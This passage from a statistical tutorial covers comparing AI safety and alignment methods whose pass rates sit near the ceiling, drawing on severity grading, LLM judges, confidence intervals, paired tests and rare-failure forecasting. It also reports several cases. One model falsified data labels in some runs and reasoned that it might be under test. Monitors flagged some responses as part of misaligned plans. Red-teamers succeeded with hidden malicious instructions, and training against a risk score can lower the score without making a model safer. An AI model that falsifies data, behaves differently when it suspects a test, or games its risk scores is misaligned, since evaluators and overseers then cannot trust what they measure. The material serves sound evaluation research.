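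Severity also depends on what the user asked for. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, analysed prompts and responses that people had rated on the same four levels, from safe to high. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36%, and more harmful in 3%. LLM graders were less dependable because they detected harm in prompts and in responses at different rates, and calibration data didn't remove the difference. An evaluator who uses an LLM for both ratings could therefore find a change in severity that is caused by the grader.

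### Refusal training and safe-completions compared by severity

Yuan and colleagues used their scale to compare safe-completions training with refusal training, the older comply-or-refuse approach. Safe-completions training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and a mild violation lowers the safety score less than a severe one.

The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training in a controlled experiment. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is closer to real use, but those models differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. One LLM grader marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policies, and another rated its severity without seeing the policies.

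In the controlled experiment, the safe-completions model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two were about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. A pass rate would have shown only these results, but the severity ratings also showed that the safe-completions model's failures were milder on all three kinds of request. On malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, it failed slightly more often than the refusal-trained model, but the researchers judged that the extra failures were probably less severe.

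The largest published difference comes from 620 prompts related to biological weapons, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the training method. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the failures again became milder.

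The percentage of unsafe answers that are severe can mislead, because each policy has its own set of failures. Suppose a new training method cuts mild failures from 40 to 10 and severe ones from 10 to 6. Both counts fall, but the severe share of failures rises from 20% to 37.5%. Dividing by all answers, safe and unsafe, avoids this problem. Yuan and colleagues also report severity this way in an appendix, and the shift towards milder failures remains.

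Safe-completions training penalizes severe violations most, so an LLM's severity ratings may favour a model that learned from similar ratings. Human reviewers provide a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people rated each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), without seeing OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Share rated 2 or 3 | Average rating | Change in answers rated 0 |
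|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, controlled | 87% | 2.51 | |
| Safe-completions, controlled | 90% | 2.57 | Down 33% |
| o3 | 85% | 2.46 | |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 2.59 | Down 50% |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers rated 0 or 1 fell by about a quarter, from 13% to 10%, while the share rated 0 fell by a third. This somewhat larger proportional drop in the worst failures supports the LLM grader's result. However, the finer scale did not make the gap easier to detect. The difference in average rating is about five standard errors, and the difference in pass rate is about six if each prompt drew four independent ratings.

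The researchers also had an LLM rate the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). On malicious requests, the safe-completions model scored more than a point higher than the refusal-trained one. Human reviewers found the safe-completions model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Policies G and H differ in the same way, and counting failures would not reveal the difference.

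### Why a finer scale can saturate too

Adding levels to a score helps only if the results fall on different levels. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded four tool-using models by how serious their actions became under attack. Three of them stayed at the lowest level in every episode, so the severity scale could not distinguish them, and neither could their attack success rates, which were all 0%. The scale was more informative about a defence that cut the success rate to zero, because it showed that one episode (2%) still reached level 4. That result is a reason to look further, but one episode is too few to estimate a rate.

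The judge may also leave most of a scale unused. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked LLM judges to rate pairs of answers on a 9-point scale and then on a 99-point one. On the 99-point scale, the share of tied pairs fell from 35% to 24% with Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% with GPT-4o.

Grading instructions can also push scores to the maximum. Under the StrongREJECT grading prompt, as reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the judge should err towards higher scores and choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. This is sensible if missing a harmful answer is worse than exaggerating its harm, but it gives borderline answers the same maximum score as the most harmful ones.

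Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best score range depended on the judge and the dataset. An evaluator can try several ranges on a small sample and plot the ratings before grading everything.

### Averaging a judge's possible ratings

An LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely rating. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 10 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another a 95% chance of a 10 and a 5% chance of a 9. Both receive a 10, but their probability-weighted average ratings are 9.6 and 9.95.

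Wang and colleagues compared a judge's most likely rating with the average of its rating distribution in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of them. When judges rated RewardBench answers one at a time, without first writing an explanation, averaging raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on the 9-point scale, the average was higher for the better answer 72% of the time, so the answers in many of those ties did differ in quality.

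The method needs no extra judging, but it does need access to the judge's probabilities. It also works less well if the judge reasons before rating, because nearly all the probability then usually falls on one rating. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of the rating distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Reasoning barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy, but Llama's fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

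Averaging over a judge's possible scores can't remove the ceiling. If the judge assigns a 99.9% probability to a score of 10 for each of two answers, their average scores will be almost equal. Any remaining difference depends on tiny probabilities, which may be poorly calibrated.

### Rating answers in groups

Showing the judge several answers at once lets it compare them. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on machine translation. They had two LLM judges rate translations singly and in groups of two to four, and counted how often each judge gave the maximum score. The ranges below cover seven datasets. Ranking accuracy is the average share of pairs the judge ordered correctly on the six datasets with external reference rankings.

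| Judge | Maximum scores, rated singly | Maximum scores, rated in groups | Ranking accuracy, singly | Ranking accuracy, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% to 64% | 22% to 40% | 56.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% to 47% | 3% to 13% | 51.7% | 67.7% |

The accuracy measure counts a tie as an error when the reference ranking has a winner, so some of the gain may come simply from giving fewer ties. Gemini also still had many maximum scores under group rating.

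The researchers then trained the same translation policy with different rewards, using GRPO, which learns from differences within a group of answers. One reward model rated translations one at a time, another, GRRM, rated them in groups, and a third was an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs. A separate LLM judge scored the resulting policies out of 100.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
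|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Single ratings | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Group ratings (GRRM) | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The reward from single ratings rose quickly and flattened near its maximum early in training, leaving the policy little to learn from, while the reward from group ratings rose more slowly and kept varying. On translation into English, all three rewards ended within about a point of each other. The collapse in the other translation directions happened because the policy tended to write English when the task called for another language, and the single-rating model didn't penalize this.

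Saturation is only part of the explanation, because the ordinary reward model has no maximum score, yet the policy trained with it also drifted into English and ended no better than it started on the European languages. A judge that fails to detect the wrong language will reward such responses on any scale. Comparing a correct translation with a wrong one may make the mistake easier to detect.

To compare two alignment methods this way, an evaluator can put unlabeled answers from both policies in the same group, in random order. The scores are relative, so the best of four bad answers may still score highly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they used single ratings alongside a human reference translation to report each system's overall quality. A safety comparison likewise needs an absolute check for harm before an evaluator can use group ratings to judge which harmless answer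 is better.

### What side-by-side comparison of correct answers can predict

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested four methods for predicting how well models would do on harder items, one of which was comparing correct solutions in pairs. The table compares the four methods' errors with those of the baseline, which used scores alone.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
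| Scores alone | 1.37 |
| Measurable features of the text, such as length | 0.86 |
| Embeddings, which turn the text into a list of numbers | 1.01 |
| Rating each solution from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Comparing solutions in pairs | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of 5.3. The other three methods did not significantly beat the baseline on the study's main test, which also penalizes unstable predictions. But embeddings and single ratings had significantly lower squared error in a simpler comparison, so they probably carry some information.

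On one physics question, a weak model and a much stronger one both answered correctly, and the judge gave each a 6 out of 10. When the same judge compared the two solutions side by side, it picked the stronger model's regardless of which came first, because that model had derived the result instead of recalling it. The judge missed a mistake in the derivation. It was right about which model was stronger, but it might have wrongly preferred a weak model that had learned to write long derivations.

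Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's set of models, compared with $2 to $7 for single ratings. Adding more comparisons didn't always help, because a judge's consistent mistakes don't average out.

The advantage also shrank as saturation became more complete. In the main test, which kept items that the three strongest earlier models had solved, the pairwise error was 0.19 times the baseline's. When the researchers kept only items that every model had solved, it rose to 0.49 times. In science, where solutions are often short, the error was slightly higher than the baseline's.

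A change in how models work caused the judges' clearest failure. In early 2025, judges calibrated on older models greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem at length before answering. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37. Two alignment methods that produce very different styles of answer could cause a similar error.

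The study measured capability, and whether the approach works for alignment remains to be tested. A long coding solution gives a judge many signs of skill, while a refusal may be two sentences long and reveal little about how the policy would handle a harder request. Researchers could use the same design to test the approach for alignment by having a judge compare policies on requests that all of them handled safely, then checking whether the policies it preferred fail less often on harder requests.

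## Analysing and reporting a comparison in which almost every answer passes

Sometimes an evaluator has no harder test, or wants to measure a failure that ought to be rare. The comparison then depends on a handful of failures among hundreds or thousands of passes, and the usual statistical formulas work badly with so few failures.

### Confidence intervals close to 100%

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true pass rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed pass rate $\hat p$:

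$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The normal-approximation interval for a pass rate treats the error as symmetric. This is roughly true at 50% but not near the ceiling, where an observed rate can fall well below the true one but has little room to exceed it. If every answer passes, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates $p$ would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

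$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

| Passes | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 300 of 300 | 100% to 100% | 98.7% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |
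| 298 of 300 | 98.4% to 100.3% | 97.6% to 99.8% | 97.6% to 99.9% |
| 985 of 1,000 | 97.7% to 99.3% | 97.5% to 99.1% | 97.5% to 99.2% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, averaged over true rates from 0 to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest coverage when samples were small and rates were high.

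Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval too wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* treats the Wilson and exact intervals as equally reasonable, and reports that the Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. For a claim that a serious failure is rare, the exact interval's guaranteed coverage is probably worth a little extra width.

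The bootstrap, which resamples the answers, also gives an interval with no width when every answer passed, because every resample contains only passes. The same happens when an evaluator resamples whole groups of related prompts, such as rewritten versions of one request. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model that let the pass rate vary between groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

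### What a test with no failures can show

If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ independent answers all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and getting the limit down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. The exact intervals in the table are slightly wider because they are two-sided, whereas these limits are one-sided.

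Two policies can both get a perfect score even if one fails ten times as often as the other. With 300 prompts, a policy that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing them all, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has an 86% chance.

The rule also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the ones that matter and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$. No similar correction can account for prompts unlike those in the test.

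The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no failures in several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 5% to 55% of runs on these tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Even within one setting, how much a clean result shows depends on the number of runs. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 runs without a failure and about 0.3% after 1,000.

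The card's largest test replayed 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks in simulation. An automated monitor gave none of Astra's responses its highest severity rating, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such responses could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks.

Changing the situation can shift the failure rate by far more than this margin. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found no falsified data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which puts the upper limit on the falsification rate at 0.015%. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Astra also often reasoned that it might be in a test. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, more runs of the same kind won't show how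 it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

### Comparing two policies on the same prompts

Suppose two policies answer the same 1,000 prompts. The first passes 985 and the second 990.

| | Second policy passes | Second policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| First policy passes | 978 | 7 |
| First policy fails | 12 | 3 |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the prompts on which the policies disagree, here 19. If the policies were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any given disagreement. The probability that one particular policy would win at least 12 of the 19 is 0.18, and the probability that either would is 0.36, so a gap this large would often arise by chance.

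Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided test because they want to know only whether a faster version of a model has become worse. A comparison of alignment methods usually needs the two-sided test, since either method could be better.

An interval is more informative than the test alone. If $b$ prompts favour the second policy and $c$ favour the first, the difference in pass rate is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

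$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Here the difference is 0.5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.436, so the 95% interval runs from −0.35 to 1.35 points. This interval is also a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results for small samples.

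Pairing helps less near the ceiling than elsewhere. Kübler and colleagues describe two models that each pass about half the questions and disagree on a tenth of them. Ignoring the pairing in that case would make the standard error about 2.2 times its correct size. In the 1,000-prompt example, ignoring it would make the standard error only 14% too large, because the policies share just 3 failures.

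Some disagreements come from rerunning a model rather than from differences between policies. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B with changes that in theory shouldn't affect its answers, such as different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores flipped, which is similar to the 1.9% of prompts on which the policies disagreed here. Llama passed only about 42% of the questions, so it probably had more borderline cases than a policy near the ceiling would. Running each policy twice shows how many flips to expect from rerunning alone.

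If a report gives only each model's total failures, readers can still bound the number of tasks that both models failed. In the simulation of coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as serious. If it flagged no task for both models, the difference is 3.8 standard errors. If it flagged Sol on all 34 tasks where it flagged Astra, the difference is 6.2 standard errors. Chance is a poor explanation in either case, but the monitor could be better at spotting one model's failures than the other's.

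### Testing for equivalence

The non-significant result on the 1,000 prompts doesn't show that the two policies are equally good. That claim needs an equivalence test, in which the evaluator decides beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger.

With a margin of 1 percentage point, the standard procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a lead of 1 point or more for the second policy and one against a lead of that size for the first. The policies pass both tests if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and 1 points. Here the interval runs from −0.22 to 1.22 points, so the evaluator can't rule out that the second policy is better by more than a point.

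The data therefore establish neither a difference nor equivalence, so it would be wrong to report "no difference". A fair statement is that the second policy passed 5 more prompts per thousand, and that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 fewer to 14 more.

With the same rate of disagreement, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 1 point would require about 1,600 prompts if the policies were truly equal. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 points would require about 6,000.

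A margin of 1 point is also generous near 99%, where it can mean a threefold difference in failures. The evaluator can instead look at the ratio of disagreements won by each policy. The second policy won 12 and lost 7, a ratio of 1.7, with an exact 95% interval of 0.62 to 5.1. Because this interval includes 1 and extends to 5.1, the test settles little about which policy is better or by how much.

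### Asking for several answers to each prompt

Policies usually give a different answer each time, so an evaluator can sample $k$ answers to a prompt and count a success only if all of them pass. If each answer passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of success is $p^k$. With $k = 50$, a pass rate of 0.98 gives a success rate of 0.36, and a pass rate of 0.99 gives 0.61.

Counting a prompt as passed only if all its answers pass makes the gap between the policies wider and easier to see, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that they differ. Suppose each policy gives 50 answers to each of 100 prompts. The expected gap in the share of prompts with no failures is then about 3.5 standard errors, compared with about 4.1 when all 5,000 answers from each policy are counted separately. The all-or-nothing score loses information because it treats one failure out of 50 the same as ten.

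Repeated sampling is useful because real failures aren't spread evenly across prompts. A policy with an average pass rate of 0.98 might fail 2% of the time on every prompt, or it might always fail on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. With one answer per prompt, both give a pass rate of about 98%. With 50 answers per prompt, the first policy has no failures on 36% of prompts and the second has none on 98%.

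The ranking of two policies can reverse for the same reason. A policy that always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest has a lower pass rate than one that fails 1% of the time on every prompt, but it answers far more prompts without a single failure in 50 tries. The single-answer rate is the better guide to how often ordinary users will see a failure, while the 50-answer rate better reflects what a persistent attacker can achieve.

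OpenAI reports both kinds of figure for GPT-6 Astra. When the security company Gray Swan tested it with hidden malicious instructions, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 0.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true averages per attempt are probably higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others and repeated successes on the same scenario count only once.

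### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A model in public use may receive millions of times as many prompts as a test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to use prompts that have not yet caused a failure to estimate what will happen at a larger scale.

They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refused once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure when each is asked once is

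$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

The highest elicitation probabilities matter most, so the method extrapolates from them. It converts each probability $p$ to the score $-\log(-\log p)$, then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor.

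Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the riskiest in 1,000 typically has a probability of 0.01. The factor is then two-thirds, and the forecast continues as follows.

| Number of prompts | $-\log p$ for the riskiest | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 0.05 |
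| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 0.13 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Forecasts of the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

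Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They forecast whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

An error of up to a factor of ten is tolerable for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but it is large for comparing two alignment methods. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous prompt on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. They were right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

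The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method's forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction, but can be too low if the test misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. Developers can also fine-tune a model to make its failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) did this, and warns that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. If only one of two policies had such training, their forecasts need to be checked against measurements that neither policy was trained on.

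### Regression for censored and graded scores

Tobit regression for ratings censored at a maximum $b$ assumes that the underlying quality is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each score below the maximum contributes its normal density to the likelihood. A score at the maximum contributes only the probability that the underlying quality is at least $b$, which is $\Phi\big((\mu-b)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

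Suppose 95% of one policy's answers and 97% of another's score 10 out of 10. The policies' mean qualities are then 1.64 and 1.88 of their own standard deviations above the ceiling, respectively. If the standard deviations are equal, the second policy has the higher mean. If the first policy's standard deviation is 1.5 times the second's, its mean is 2.47 of the second policy's standard deviations above the ceiling, and the order reverses. With so few scores below the maximum, the data give little evidence about which assumption is right.

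Ordinal regression suits graded scores such as severity levels, because it uses their order without assuming equal steps between them. A common version models the log-odds that an answer is at harm level $j$ or worse as

$$\tau_j + \beta x,$$

where $\tau_j$ is a separate threshold for each level and $x$ is 0 for one policy and 1 for the other. The single coefficient $\beta$ means that changing policy must multiply the odds by the same amount at every level.

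That assumption can hide the most important difference. Policies E and F from the previous section each gave 20 harmful answers per thousand, but 2 of E's and 12 of F's were seriously harmful. The odds ratio is about 6 for serious harm and exactly 1 for any harm. A single coefficient comparing E and F would be close to zero, because they have the same number of answers at or beyond every other threshold. The evaluator should calculate the odds ratio at each threshold before combining the ratios.

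### Item response models and the choice of prompts

Item response theory covers models like the one Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels. In its two-parameter version, a policy of ability $\theta$ passes prompt $j$ with probability $p = \sigma(a_j(\theta - b_j))$, where $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates policies. The prompt's information about the policy's ability is

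$$I_j = a_j^2\,p(1-p).$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total information. With $a_j = 1$, a thousand prompts that a policy passes 99% of the time give a total information of 9.9, and 40 prompts that it passes half the time give 10. The 40 harder prompts therefore measure its ability just as precisely as the thousand easier ones.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to choose prompts from six safety benchmarks. Its adaptive method picks each prompt based on the model's answers so far, like the method that needed only 41 HellaSwag questions. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 adversarial prompts, but six per model were enough to rank ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (rank correlation 0.91).

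The number of prompts saved varied a lot between benchmarks. On HarmBench, randomly chosen prompts did as well as those selected for being informative. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, the adaptive method hadn't reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556. As with Arena-Hard, a test that ranks varied models well may not be able to separate two closely matched policies.

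Spagliardi and colleagues also found that ability estimates separated models whose scores were close together. On a set of 1,000 red-teaming prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of this spread comes from the same stretching that log-odds produce. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and 1 failure, so the raw counts already show the difference.

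Ability estimates are least certain at the top of the scale. When a model fails only one prompt, its results contain almost no information about how far its ability exceeds the prompts' difficulty, so the estimate depends heavily on that one prompt and on the range of abilities the analyst assumed beforehand. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the estimated information fell to almost zero for a large share of items, and that the problem was worst for the strongest and weakest models. Averaging over the uncertainty in each item's difficulty largely prevented this, but it could substantially change which items were chosen.

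*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that the pass rate on the chosen prompts does not estimate the pass rate on the whole test, because the method picks prompts for how informative they are, not how typical. Adaptive selection also gives each policy different prompts, so a paired test is no longer possible.

For two alignment methods, a fixed subset is therefore more practical. The evaluator can estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination from other models, then give both policies the prompts that should be most informative at their level. Estimating these values from the two policies themselves would risk favouring one of them, as building a test from one policy's failures does. Spagliardi and colleagues found that fixed subsets could use at least 80% fewer prompts on most of their benchmarks.

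Their model treats safety as a single trait, but a policy that refuses direct requests well and gives in to disguised ones doesn't fit on one ability scale. The model also reduces graded judgments to pass or fail, which discards severity. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) addresses this second problem by extending adaptive testing to continuous scores.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a near-ceiling comparison if the report includes the following:

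- the number of prompts, answers per prompt and failures for each policy, as counts as well as percentages
- how many prompts both policies failed and how many only one failed
- the difference with its interval and the method used to calculate it, or an upper limit on the failure rate where there were no failures
- the margin for any claim of equivalence, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
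- the number of training runs per method and how much their scores varied
- the evidence about headroom, such as the estimated attainable maximum or the score of a stronger model, with the settings used for any saturation index
- the grader's error rates on each policy's answers, and whether either policy trained on the grader's scores
- the version of the test, the system prompt and the date, with every policy rerun after any change
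- the assumptions behind any Tobit, ordinal or item response model, alongside the plain failure counts
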